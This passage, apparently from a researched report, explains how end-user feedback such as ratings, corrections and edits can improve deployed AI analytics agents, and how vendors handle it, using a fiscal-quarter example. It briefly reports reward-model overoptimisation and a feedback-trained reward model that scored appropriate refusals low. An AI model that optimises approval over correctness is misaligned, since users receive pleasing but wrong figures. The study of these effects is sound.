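# Using end-user feedback to improve deployed AI agents, especially in analytics tools

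## What is end-user feedback, and what can it change in a deployed agent?

An analytics agent is an AI system that answers questions about an organisation's data. A person types a question in ordinary language, and the agent writes a query (usually in SQL, the standard language for databases), runs it, and presents the result as a number, table or chart. Companies deploy these agents so that people in sales or finance can get figures without waiting for an analyst. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built for its own staff to query a platform of 70,000 datasets.

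End-user feedback is any sign of how the person using a deployed agent received its answer. The user might click a thumbs-down, type a correction, rephrase the question, edit the result or give up. Reactions from paid annotators don't count. Feedback is explicit when the user intends it as feedback and implicit when someone infers it from the user's behaviour.

Using end-user feedback to improve a system is older than today's language models. Search engines have long treated a click as weak evidence that a result was relevant. There were also earlier chatbots that kept learning from their conversations after deployment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites several dialogue studies from 2019 as influences on its method, which most developers have since adopted.

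### How an agent gets "last quarter" wrong

The software around the model first assembles the context, meaning everything the model reads before answering. According to Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*, the context in Genie, a commercial analytics agent, includes the names and descriptions of tables and columns, example queries, plain-text instructions and the earlier part of the conversation. The software selects whatever looks relevant to the question. The model then writes a query, the database runs it, and the user sees an answer with the underlying table. Some agents also check their intermediate results. OpenAI's agent tries again if, for instance, a faulty filter has returned no rows.

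Suppose that on 6 December a user asks for "revenue last quarter". The company's revenue was 10 million in July, 11 million in August, 12 million in September and 15 million in October. Nothing in the context defines "quarter", so the agent takes the last complete calendar quarter, July to September, and answers 33 million. But this company's fiscal year starts in February, so its last complete quarter ran from August to October, when revenue was 38 million. The query ran without error and the addition is right, but the answer is 5 million lower than the one the finance department would give.

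Mistakes like this are common enough that vendors document them. Databricks' *Troubleshoot Genie Agents* lists misunderstood jargon as its first problem and gives the example of a "year" that means a fiscal year starting in February or March. Microsoft advises people who configure its data agents to define what "quarter" means.

### What a complaint can mean

A thumbs-down under the 33 million is ambiguous. The user may think the figure is factually wrong. If the agent had answered 32 million because its query dropped some September orders, the figure would be wrong for July to September, and the fix would be in the query or the data. The actual answer instead breaks a shared convention. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this, because the company chose its fiscal calendar and that choice can't be inferred from its orders. Or perhaps the user just dislikes the answer because she wanted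 a monthly breakdown, fewer decimals, or a better result.

Whoever acts on the complaint has to work out which kind it is, because an error of fact concerns everyone, a convention concerns everyone who works under it, and a dislike may concern only one person. The categories are easily mixed. In Databricks' *Tune Genie Agent quality*, a sample list of general instructions, which apply to every question from every user, includes both "Fiscal year starts in February" and "Always respond in Spanish". The first is a fact about the company, but the second could be company policy or the preference of whoever wrote the list.

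### Three places where a correction can land

Say the user types a correction: we use fiscal quarters, so last quarter was August to October. That sentence can alter the agent's later answers by changing the context that all users share, a record of this one user's preferences, or the model's weights, which are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. (Harrison Chase of LangChain, a firm that sells tools for building agents, counts a further layer. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, separates out the "harness", the code and fixed instructions around the model. Changing it is software development, and the result reaches all users much as a change to the shared context does.)

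**Shared context.** A curator, the person entitled to change the agent's instructions, definitions and approved queries, adds a line stating that the third quarter runs from August to October. From the next question on, everybody gets 38 million. One report from one user is enough, because the curator can check it against the finance calendar. Databricks' *Test and monitor a Genie Agent* uses nearly the same case, with the same months, as its sample repair. Feedback alone never changes that agent's behaviour, so the repair has to wait until someone with editing rights makes it. Deleting the line undoes the change, but 38 million stays in any slides people have already copied it into.

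**One user's record.** The agent can instead save the correction as a note about one person and add it to the context whenever that person asks something. When a user corrects OpenAI's data agent, it offers to save the lesson either to personal memory or to a global memory that serves everyone, and users can edit the saved notes. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that an agent can also infer such notes unprompted, though they tested this on writing assistants, not analytics tools. Their system compares its draft with the user's edited version, has a language model describe a preference that would explain the edits ("bullet points", for example), and adds that description to the prompt when a similar task comes up. Over 200 rounds, its drafts needed less editing than those of the alternatives they tried, although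 a language model simulated the user. Such a note takes little effort or time to add and is easy to remove. But a fiscal calendar shouldn't be stored for only one user, because the user who complained would now get 38 million while her colleague in the same meeting would get 33 million for the same question.

**Model weights.** Changing the weights is a much larger undertaking, and the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes this practical, since training needs scores for far more answers than people could rate. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors write sample answers for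 GPT-3 to imitate, then rank between four and nine outputs per prompt. They trained a reward model on about 33,000 prompts and used it to train GPT-3 further, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The contractors preferred the outputs of a small model trained in this way to those of an ordinary GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

Users' reactions can replace the contractors' comparisons, but only in large numbers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model for Meta's chatbot on a million examples labelled by whether the user had reacted with a heart. One round of training the chatbot itself then took 256 high-end processors a day or two. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the makers of the code editor Cursor release a retrained coding model as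 often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interaction because the signal is so noisy.

An analytics agent inside one firm gets far less traffic than that. Only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages received a heart, and Han and colleagues oversampled until hearts made up a tenth of the training set. If those 100,000 hearts were all distinct, they came from roughly 100 million messages. OpenAI's data platform has some 3,500 internal users. If each asked ten questions every working day, the agent would need more than eleven years to receive that many messages. This comparison is crude, since people at work may click more readily than people chatting and a narrower task may need fewer examples, but the gap is wide enough to remain even if the estimate is well off.

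Changes to weights also have the widest reach, which can be a problem. If a vendor trained the fiscal-quarter lesson into a model that several companies share, the model's answers would shift towards August to October even at companies whose quarters follow the calendar. Chase points out that developers could in theory train a small add-on set of weights for each user, but that in practice they mostly train for the agent as a whole. He also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new material gets worse at things it used to do well. Gao and colleagues worry that retraining can invalidate the safety tests a model passed before release. An operator can always restore the previous version, but can't remove only the lesson about quarters.

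| | Shared context | One user's record | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Next question, once a curator has acted | Next question | Hours at the very fastest, often days or more |
| Reach | Everyone who uses the agent | One person | Everyone whom the retrained model serves |
| Reversal | Edit or delete the entry | Edit or delete the note | Restore an earlier version and lose the whole round |
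| Data needed | One correction that someone has checked | One correction or a few edits | Very large numbers of reactions |

The choice is easy for the fiscal quarter because somebody can write down the rule. Training is better suited to behaviour that nobody can specify in a sentence, such as how much explanation to put around a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method in its title to such hard-to-specify problems.

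### How users differ from paid annotators

Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors had detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, but they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors also had to guess what the person asking had wanted, because they had not asked the questions themselves. No instructions could remove that handicap. A contractor shown the question "revenue last quarter" and the answer "33 million" would have no reason to object.

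The finance manager who asked the question is well placed to notice a wrong answer, because she knows the company's calendar and is about to show the figure to the board. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) treats users as the best judges of answers to their own questions. But nobody screens users, gives them guidelines or pays them to be careful. An employer can test contractors by including questions with known answers or by asking the same question twice, but neither method works on users, who bring their own questions.

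Cai and Li model this carelessness with a formula. A user who sees answers A and B picks A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of people who would prefer A and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If 70% of people would prefer A, a fully attentive user picks it 70% of the time, a half-attentive one 60%, and one with η = 0 50%. If one answer comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, they can estimate each user's η from how often that user picks the stronger model's answer, and drop the careless users. This addresses inattention but not ignorance, because under this formula a fully attentive user only matches what people in general prefer. If most people would take 33 million at face value, she probably will too.

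That limitation is serious in analytics because a person who asks for a revenue figure usually doesn't have it, so she can't judge the answer just by reading it, as she could a poem. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent at the online marketplace Thumbtack and stored a trace of each run's steps and queries. In one case the agent compared first-quarter revenue with the year before and came within about 0.3% of the expert's figures, but it used the wrong source table and left out the breakdown needed to explain the change. Across 30 runs on finance questions, the more capable of two configurations always produced a complete and plausible answer, but it didn't use the prescribed table on 15 runs and skipped the required breakdown on 27. No users rated these answers, so the results don't measure how many people would have been misled, but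 they do indicate how much a reader would have to detect without seeing the trace.

### Approval as a proxy

Approval is therefore a measurable proxy for a good answer, and users can approve of wrong answers or reject right ones. A new employee who has never heard of the fiscal calendar might give the wrong figure, 33 million, a thumbs-up. After the fix, a colleague who remembers 33 million from an old report might give the correct figure, 38 million, a thumbs-down. Comparisons have the same problem. Lambert notes that the answer people choose is often just the better of those offered, not a correct one. A user shown 33 million with and without a tidy chart can sincerely prefer one version without considering whether the figure covers the right quarter.

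Han and colleagues call the heart a practical proxy and don't claim to be optimising satisfaction itself. Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them as a friendly goodbye. The reward model trained on hearts also tended to give low scores to refusals, including appropriate ones, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. A manager may well withhold positive feedback in the same way when an analytics agent tells her the data can't answer her question.

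Training on approval adds a second proxy, because the reward model's score stands in for approval, which itself stands in for quality. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a graph of what typically happens as training continues. The reward model's score keeps rising, while the score from a separate "gold" model, which represents the true objective, rises and then falls.

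The damage a mistaken reaction does depends on how it is used. A curator who receives a complaint about the 38 million can check the finance calendar and dismiss it. When reactions are used to train the model's weights, nobody reads them one by one, and the new employee's thumbs-up counts as much as the finance manager's.

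## Which signals can an interface collect?

A curator can check a complaint only if she can tell what it was about, which depends on what the interface lets users do and what it records when they do it. If an agent answers 33 million when the figure for the company's fiscal quarter is 38 million, the user might click a thumbs-down, pick a reason from a menu, write a comment, change the query, argue with the agent, or just paste the number into a slide and leave.

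More detailed feedback helps a model correct more of its errors. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model plant errors in good answers to hard questions, then asked that model and a smaller one to fix them. The smaller model fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when also given the solution. The larger model went from 86% to 96% over the same steps, since it could find most of the errors without help. The larger model also wrote the feedback, and real users may be less clear. The gap between "wrong" and "use August to October" is probably wider in analytics, because a model can often find a planted error by thinking harder about the question, but it can't work out a company's fiscal calendar that way.

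### Ratings, reasons and comments

**Binary ratings.** A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes one click and records only whether the user's rating was positive or negative. A thumbs-down doesn't show what the user thought was wrong with the 33 million. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out with eBay, reviewed 40 products with AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback, most commonly with thumbs. When 13 eBay users were shown a prototype, a five-star scale did worse than thumbs because people weren't sure what it covered and found it needlessly detailed.

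Few users rate an agent's answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings fell in about 2% of conversations, so readers need to know whether a response rate is per turn or per conversation. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) reports thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on fewer than 2% of the outputs of Asta, a research assistant for scientists. Neither is an analytics tool, though both serve people at work. At Google's per-turn rate, an analytics agent that answered 5,000 questions a month would collect about 30 ratings.

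Interfaces collect more feedback when they ask users for it directly. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial of a genomics agent that collected 96 feedback submissions for 111 conversations because participants had agreed to report after each analysis. A sales team is unlikely to give feedback as regularly. According to *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025), a passive button in ordinary software also typically brings in less feedback than a dialog that opens by itself.

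But surveys that interrupt users can hurt business metrics. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes experiments at LinkedIn that compared users who saw a survey inside the product with users who didn't, and the surveys consistently caused short-term drops in these metrics. LinkedIn makes a different group of users eligible each week so that nobody sees the survey constantly.

**Reason menus.** A second click can attach a reason to the rating. An option such as "wrong time period" would distinguish the fiscal-quarter mistake from a query that dropped some orders, if the menu includes it. The order of the options also affects what people pick. *On Design of Problem Token Questions in Quality of Experience Surveys* (2018) compared fixed and shuffled lists of problems in surveys about call quality. Shuffling cut the response rate for the option that had been first by more than 20%,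 and on phones, people chose options that required scrolling 49% less often. If "wrong number" is always first in an analytics menu, some people will pick it when a later option fits better. Frik and colleagues found that eight options were manageable, but most participants either weren't sure they could select several or assumed they couldn't.

**Comments.** A free-text box lets the user write "our quarter ended in October", which is enough for a curator to act on. But the user has to know what is wrong and be able to describe it. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of chatbots and coding assistants. Several could tell that an answer was off but struggled to explain why, and their comments were often vague, such as a request to improve the flow. The analytics equivalent would be "numbers look off", which adds almost nothing to a thumbs-down.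 The box's label can also mislead users. When one asked for "any other feedback", some of the eBay participants thought the box was only for problems missing from the menu.

Placement affects whether users find these controls. All 13 eBay participants noticed thumbs below an answer, whereas controls that appear only on hovering, or sit inside a menu, are harder to find. Many participants understood from a visible label, such as "Give feedback", that they could leave details as well as a vote. Even so, when a response combined text with recommended listings, they disagreed about whether the thumbs applied to the listings, the whole response or the feature itself. An analytics answer may contain a number, a chart, a table and an explanation, so the same confusion seems likely there. These observations come from a few people trying a shopping prototype, so they show what can go wrong but don't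 measure how often it happens.

Several of the inexperienced people Sharma and colleagues interviewed said they didn't know they could give feedback, and they tended to give up instead. If new employees behave the same way, the ratings will come mostly from people who already know the tool.

### Edits to an answer or query

If a user changes a query's dates from July–September to August–October, the interface can store both versions, and the difference between them shows exactly what changed. This takes much more effort than a click, since the user has to be able to read SQL and locate the fault. *GenEdit* (2025), a system that turns business questions into SQL, reduces that effort by letting the user criticise a query in plain language. It then proposes edits to its stored knowledge, which the user can review, alter and try out before regenerating the query.

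An edit doesn't always show whether the user is correcting the agent or has changed her mind about what she wants. Changing the dates to October alone, for example, looks more like a new question than a correction. Even a clear correction gives the right months for only one query and not the rule for choosing them, so someone still has to infer that the fiscal year starts in February.

### Follow-up messages

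Users also react in the conversation itself. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts such reactions into one positive and four negative categories. One author read 300 multi-turn chatbot conversations, excluded the non-English and offensive ones, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223. The examples below apply the paper's categories to the answer of 33 million.

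| Category | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | Confirms or thanks | "Great, thanks." | 9 |
| Rephrasing | Repeats the request or words it differently | "Revenue for the quarter that just closed?" | 37 |
| Error with correction | Points out the error and supplies information to fix it | "No, our last quarter was August to October." | 18 |
| Error without correction | Points out the error only | "That's not right." | 13 |
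| Asking for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Which months does that cover?" | 24 |

Among a user's follow-up messages, only a correction gives a curator something to check immediately. "That's not right" gives no more information than a thumbs-down, and "Great, thanks" may come from someone who hasn't checked the dates. A rephrased question is harder to interpret because the user doesn't mention the first answer. If she types "revenue for August to October", the new wording contains the date range she wants now, but it doesn't show that she meant the same range the first time.

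This scheme counts a request for clarification as mildly negative. But in analytics, asking for clarification may be the most useful habit a user can have, and frequent requests would be a good reason to print the dates beside every total.

These messages take less effort than a separate comment because they also help the user get an answer. Users therefore have much more reason to complain than to say thanks. However, Sharma and colleagues cite an automated count that found feedback in only about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations. The count of 77 in 223 left out conversations with a single exchange, where the user has no opportunity to react, which probably explains part of the difference.

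Users often say nothing about a bad answer. In *IEvoAgent*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) added categories for continuing normally, stopping, and ignoring a poor answer to move on. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label 214,111 turns from two collections of chatbot logs. After answers labelled factually incorrect, users pointed out an error 19% of the time in one collection and 26% in the other, and more than half of the time they carried on without comment. The true share of unreported errors could be higher, because the labelling model was given the user's reply before it judged the answer and would be more likely to miss an error that the user hadn't mentioned.

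### How a language model finds feedback in logs

Nobody can read every conversation, so researchers have language models do it. In a 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the model Mixtral a whole conversation and the five category definitions, each with a sample phrase. They told it to return the category and the exact words that contained the feedback. A script then discarded any result that used an invalid category or quoted words that no user had written. This check catches invented quotations but not misreadings. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model found 58 of the 101 known cases of feedback and put only 38 of those 58 in the right category. It also flagged 76 passages that were not feedback.

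The definitions were essential. When the researchers removed them and asked only for passages that revealed satisfaction, the model returned 693, and none matched the human labels. Many were users' original requests. Asking the model how confident it was didn't help, because it gave nearly everything the top score.

Later results are better but still modest. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used a prompt with worked examples to have GPT-4o-mini label every user turn after the first. It chose the correct label out of six (the five categories plus "no feedback") 49% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier prompt. The task isn't clear-cut for people either. Two of the researchers had an agreement score of 0.60 on the same labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

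Broader categories are easier to identify. Nam and colleagues used a model to classify developers' messages simply as positive, negative or neutral, and it matched human labels on 75% of a sample of 150 messages. It found some sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the number with a thumbs rating. They had to add a step to remove pasted error messages, which the model repeatedly misclassified as anger. Database errors pasted into an analytics agent would cause the same problem.

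Detecting feedback in a message is different from detecting that its writer is unhappy. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. Given only the user's next message, GPT-5.1 scored about 26% on a measure of how well it identified dissatisfaction, compared with 17.8% for random guessing. When the preceding answer was added, its score fell to about 20%, apparently because it mistook some ordinary changes of topic for complaints. A small model trained for the task reached 33%, but it scored almost as high when given the chatbot's answer without the user's reply. The dataset is small, but the most likely explanation is that many dissatisfied people write nothing that reveals their dissatisfaction. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in chatbot conversations,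 is consistent with this, since 11.5% of its instances contain an outright complaint, while 39.7% contain an attempt by the user to recover.

Even a correctly extracted complaint may not apply to other users. In the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a language model classified only 47.9% of the negative feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question. One user, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then objected that it should be vegan, which others asking for a recipe may not want.

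### Behaviour and later outcomes

Copying, exporting, rerunning and leaving require no extra effort, and software can log them for every user. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) describes a chatbot at LinkedIn that helps over 300 employees a week write queries. In 33% of its sessions, the user pastes code from the chatbot into the query editor. For Asta, Haddad and colleagues chose clicks on links to papers as their main measure of success. Thumbs ratings were rarer than clicks and worse at predicting whether a user would come back.

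Each of these actions can follow either a good answer or a bad one. One person interviewed by Sharma and colleagues accepts poor replies and fixes them by hand because that is faster than prompting again. Another, when short of time, pastes the output without thinking. A finance manager who copies 33 million into a board presentation leaves the same log entry as one who copies 38 million, so the system would count the wrong figure as a success even though it is now in the presentation. A user who reruns a query may distrust the result or want fresher data, and one who leaves may have finished or given up.

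Signals are a little more informative in combination. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding mouse movements and webcam gaze data from 59 paid online workers raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. That is a real gain, but few employers could justify filming their staff to get it.

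Later outcomes can be the strongest evidence because people have had time to discover mistakes. Cursor, for example, tracks whether its agent's edits stay in the code. In analytics, the nearest equivalent would be checking whether a team still uses a query a month later, or whether finance has replaced a figure. This requires no extra work from the user, but the signal arrives late and can be hard to trace to one answer. Continued presence is also weak evidence if nobody looks at the result, since an unopened dashboard can show data for the wrong quarter indefinitely.

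### What to store with each piece of feedback

The interface should attach every rating to the trace of the run that produced the answer. Suppose a curator finds a thumbs-down on 10 January and has only the rating and the question, "revenue last quarter", which the user asked before the new year. When she reruns the question, the agent, still using calendar quarters, returns revenue for October to December. She can't reproduce the answer the user saw or find out what was wrong with it. The trace would show her a query for July to September, and she could then easily guess that the user meant a fiscal quarter.

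A useful record for this case would look something like this:

| Field | Example | Why a curator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Revenue last quarter", 6 December, plus earlier messages | The meaning of "last quarter" depends on the date |
| Context version | Version 41, with no definition of "quarter" | A later version may already contain the fix |
| Model version | The exact release | The cause may be a new model and not the definitions |
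| Query | Sum of orders, 1 July to 30 September | It reveals the wrong period |
| Result | 33 million, as displayed | The underlying data may change afterwards |
| User role | Finance manager | It shows what she is likely to know and which data she can see |
| Feedback | Thumbs-down, "wrong time period", her comment | The original words allow someone to recheck an automatic label |

The version fields matter most once repairs begin. If version 42 adds a definition of the fiscal quarter, a thumbs-down on version 41 for lacking it needs no further work, but the same complaint about version 42 means that the repair failed or the user is mistaken. *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns against collecting ratings without linking them to agent behaviour or prompt versions. It also advises against pooling all signals,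 which can leave a few serious user reports hidden among many automated alerts.

Full records create a privacy problem. The researchers who ran the genomics trial chose not to read participants' conversations, so they couldn't tell whether a conversation without feedback was outside the study or just unreported. A stored result from an analytics agent might contain salaries or unpublished revenue, so the feedback log needs access rules at least as strict as those on the source data.

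## What do analytics tools do with feedback today?

In most analytics products, a user's complaint doesn't change later answers until someone with editing rights reads it, judges it justified and changes the shared context. Products differ in who that person is, how much of the work they automate, and whether users can bypass the reviewer by teaching the agent themselves. Most of the public information comes from vendors, whose documentation is a good guide to how the features work but weak evidence that answers improve.

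### A complaint in Databricks Genie

Suppose the finance manager asks Genie for "revenue last quarter" and gets 33 million instead of 38 million. Genie shows the question "Is this correct?" below the answer. According to Databricks, she has three options. "Yes" records that the answer looks right. "Fix it" marks it as wrong and lets her choose a common problem from a list or explain the problem. With "Request review", she asks the agent's managers to look at the exchange. They can confirm or correct the answer, and she can follow the outcome on her monitoring page.

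If she chooses "Fix it", she can either just send her explanation or have Genie use it to try again. If she explains that the company uses fiscal quarters, the second attempt may well return 38 million. But a colleague who asks the same question an hour later could still get 33 million, because user feedback alone does not change the agent's behaviour, according to Databricks. A Databricks employee who posts on the company's forum as Lu_Wang_ENB_DBX also says that ratings do not automatically tune the model.

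The complaint goes to a monitoring page, where managers can filter questions by time, rating, user or status. Databricks says its audit log also stores the email address of whoever gave a rating, so a curator who sees a thumbs-down with no comment can find out whom to ask. In this case, the curator opens the query and sees that it uses the wrong months.

The curator could correct the dates in the query, run it, and save it with the question as an example. Microsoft's *Add SQL examples and instructions to a Genie Space*, which documents Genie on Microsoft's cloud, explains that Genie can reuse an example directly when a question matches it and borrow its logic for similar questions. But if she simply types in August and October, the saved query will still return those months after the last complete quarter changes to November to January on 1 February. She needs a query that works out the dates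 from the current day, or a written instruction that defines the fiscal quarters.

She can also describe the problem to Genie Code, an assistant that proposes changes to the context for her to accept or reject. When a manager clicks "Analyze Agent Usage", Genie Code reads the messages, feedback and reported issues from the last six months, then lists common topics, recurring problems and suggested changes, with links to the conversations behind them. This could bring together a dozen complaints about "last quarter" that nobody had thought worth investigating individually. The curator can use the links to check whether the complaints share a cause.

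Each agent can hold at most 100 instructions, including example queries, so curators can't keep adding an example for every complaint. Microsoft also warns against conflicting guidance. When Genie answers with the exact text of an approved query that has adjustable parameters, it labels the answer "Trusted". If the curator has approved the wrong months, users will be more likely to believe the 33 million figure because of that label.

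### Snowflake's suggestions

Snowflake's Cortex Analyst examines the questions people often ask to find information the agent lacks, even if nobody has complained. It relies on a semantic layer, a maintained set of definitions that link business terms such as "revenue" to tables, columns and formulas. The layer can include verified queries, which pair a question with SQL that an authorised person has approved. If a user's question exactly matches a verified one, the agent can return the approved SQL instead of writing a new query, according to Snowflake's *Mining Query History to Build Better Semantic Models for AI* (2026). If the question is only similar, the agent uses the verified query as an example.

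Snowflake's *Suggestions for semantic models and views* describes how the software draws candidate verified queries from SQL that people have recently run, including queries from dashboards and worksheets, and from questions that users often ask the agent but that match no verified query. The software shows up to ten candidates at a time. A curator accepts, edits or dismisses each one, and nothing takes effect automatically. A dismissal lasts only for the current session, so a bad suggestion can come back when the page reloads.

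To find candidates in the SQL history, the software searches an index of queries from the last 90 days and keeps those that use only tables and columns already in the semantic layer. It then applies three criteria:

- Frequency: it groups queries that differ only in their literal values, such as a typed date or region, and counts how often people ran them.
- Semantic content: it favours queries with calculations, joined tables and complex conditions. A quick look at the first ten rows of a table reveals nothing about how the company defines revenue.
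- Novelty: it drops candidates that resemble an existing verified query.

A language model then writes the question that each remaining query seems to answer. Automatic checks confirm that the SQL is readable, uses columns that exist and doesn't repeat a definition.

These criteria are a reasonable way to find questions worth a curator's time, but frequency is not evidence that a query is correct. Snowflake says that its search for reusable filters ranks a condition found in 500 queries above one found in five. If fiscal quarters are correct, but 500 sales reports use calendar quarters and only five finance reports use fiscal ones, the software will rank the wrong convention higher. Grouping queries that differ only in their literal values could even hide the disagreement, since a query with July to September typed into it would count as the same query as one with August to October. None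 of the three criteria reflects whether anyone accepted or corrected the resulting figure.

Snowflake also uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output, to score whether each suggestion's SQL is correct and fits the question. Its engineers tuned the judge so that its scores better predict whether human reviewers will accept a suggestion. This should reduce the number of obviously bad suggestions. But if reviewers tend to accept calendar quarters because the SQL looks tidy, a judge tuned to their decisions will score calendar quarters highly too.

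An approved query can influence answers to other questions. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* gives the example "How many active users did we have last month?" The approved SQL contains the company's definition of "active", so the software proposes a reusable "is_active" filter for the customer table. If the curator accepts it, the agent can apply the same definition to questions that no verified query covers. The process takes a few minutes to several hours because the software may run each verified query up to four times.

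A mistake can spread in the same way. An approved revenue query that uses calendar dates might lead to a general "last quarter" filter, which would distort answers about orders and refunds. The curator must also approve the filter, which gives her a second chance to notice the mistake, but the proposed filter is based on a query that somebody has already marked as verified.

### Where other products put the approval step

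**Power BI Copilot** also relies on people preparing answers in advance. Microsoft's *Prepare your data for AI* describes "verified answers", which are visuals that a person has approved and linked to trigger phrases. Microsoft says that authors need permission to edit the underlying semantic model to set one up in the online service. Copilot can then use the answer in every report built on that model. Microsoft's *Get your data ready for AI usage in Power BI* adds that authors using the desktop version can test a change before they publish it.

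**ThoughtSpot Spotter** can learn during a conversation. According to ThoughtSpot's *Add memory from conversations*, when a user with the right permission corrects a definition, Spotter saves the correction as a rule for everyone who queries that data model and confirms this in its reply. Any user can save facts about themselves, such as their region or a preference for tables. Spotter doesn't save vague complaints such as "this looks off". Administrators have to switch on the memory feature.

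A thumbs-down has much less effect. According to ThoughtSpot's *What to do after coaching Spotter*, it only adds information to a conversation log that reviewers can read, and feedback from people who can't edit the data model affects only their own queries. If the finance manager lacks that access, her correct definition of a quarter won't reach her colleagues, but an analyst who has it could give everyone a wrong definition in a single sentence. ThoughtSpot notes that users can't edit a shared rule directly, so they have to correct it in another conversation or delete and regenerate it. In *Frequently asked questions for memory*, ThoughtSpot advises analysts to verify these rules before using them.

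Lightdash, a smaller analytics product, is testing a design that separates personal from shared learning more sharply. In Lightdash's *Agent memory*, a language model reads each conversation a few hours after its last message and decides whether it contains a lasting lesson. If so, the software saves a note for that user without asking anyone, and the agent cites the note in later answers that rely on it. To share a lesson, someone has to nominate it. A reviewer then sees the exact change and its source, and the lesson reaches other users only after someone merges the change into the project's files. Lightdash also documents a stricter version, in which only administrators and developers can modify memory and the agent saves a lesson only with the user's approval.

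The table summarises how the vendors describe their products.

| Product | Signal | Who approves | What changes | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks Genie | Yes, Fix it, review requests | A curator | Shared instructions, definitions and example queries | Once the curator acts |
| Snowflake Cortex Analyst | Frequent SQL and frequent questions | A curator | Verified queries and the semantic layer | After review; generalising takes minutes to hours more |
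| Power BI Copilot (verified answers) | An author's choice of common questions | The author | Approved visuals for set phrases | Once the author saves or publishes |
| ThoughtSpot Spotter | Explicit statements in conversation | The user, who needs permission to change shared memory | Shared or personal memory | During the conversation |
| Lightdash | Questions, corrections, ratings and comments | Nobody for personal notes; a reviewer for shared ones | Personal memory or shared project context | Personal: hours after the conversation; shared: after merging |

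### What deployed systems report

Three deployed systems have more published detail on how they store corrections or how well the results work, but none of it isolates the effect of end-user feedback on the accuracy of everyday answers.

LinkedIn employees can rate the internal chatbot's answers, certify their own queries as examples, and write notes that explain data or describe a product area. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* reports that new notes become available instantly. LinkedIn's engineers removed parts of the context one after another to find out which ones helped, testing the system on 133 questions from company experts. An LLM judge scored each query from 1 to 5.

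Without example queries, notes or explanations of jargon, 24% of answers scored at least 4. Adding examples raised the share to 49%, but adding the notes and explanations as well lowered it to 42%. The engineers suspect that irrelevant notes interfered. They ran each configuration only once, and seven percentage points is about nine questions, so the drop could be chance. Even so, the result is reason to doubt that every extra note improves an agent. The gain from examples is more convincing, but it can't all be attributed to feedback, because the examples came from existing code and wikis as well as from queries that users had certified.

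The scoring could also count an answer for the wrong quarter as a success. A score of 4 means "close to correct", and the scoring guide gives a wrong date filter as an example of a trivial fault. That fault may be trivial to someone who can read and fix the SQL, but it matters to the finance manager, who sees only the total. When experts reviewed the production version, they gave 53% of answers a 4 or 5, and their most common complaint was an incorrect filter, at 24%.

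**OpenAI.** OpenAI's data agent saves corrections that are meant to cover facts it can't easily work out from the tables. Xu and colleagues give the example of an analytics experiment that the agent could filter correctly only if it knew a particular string of text. On another question they show, the agent was still working after more than 22 minutes without memory, but finished in under a minute and a half with it. OpenAI chose this demonstration, so it is weak evidence of how the agent performs on typical questions.

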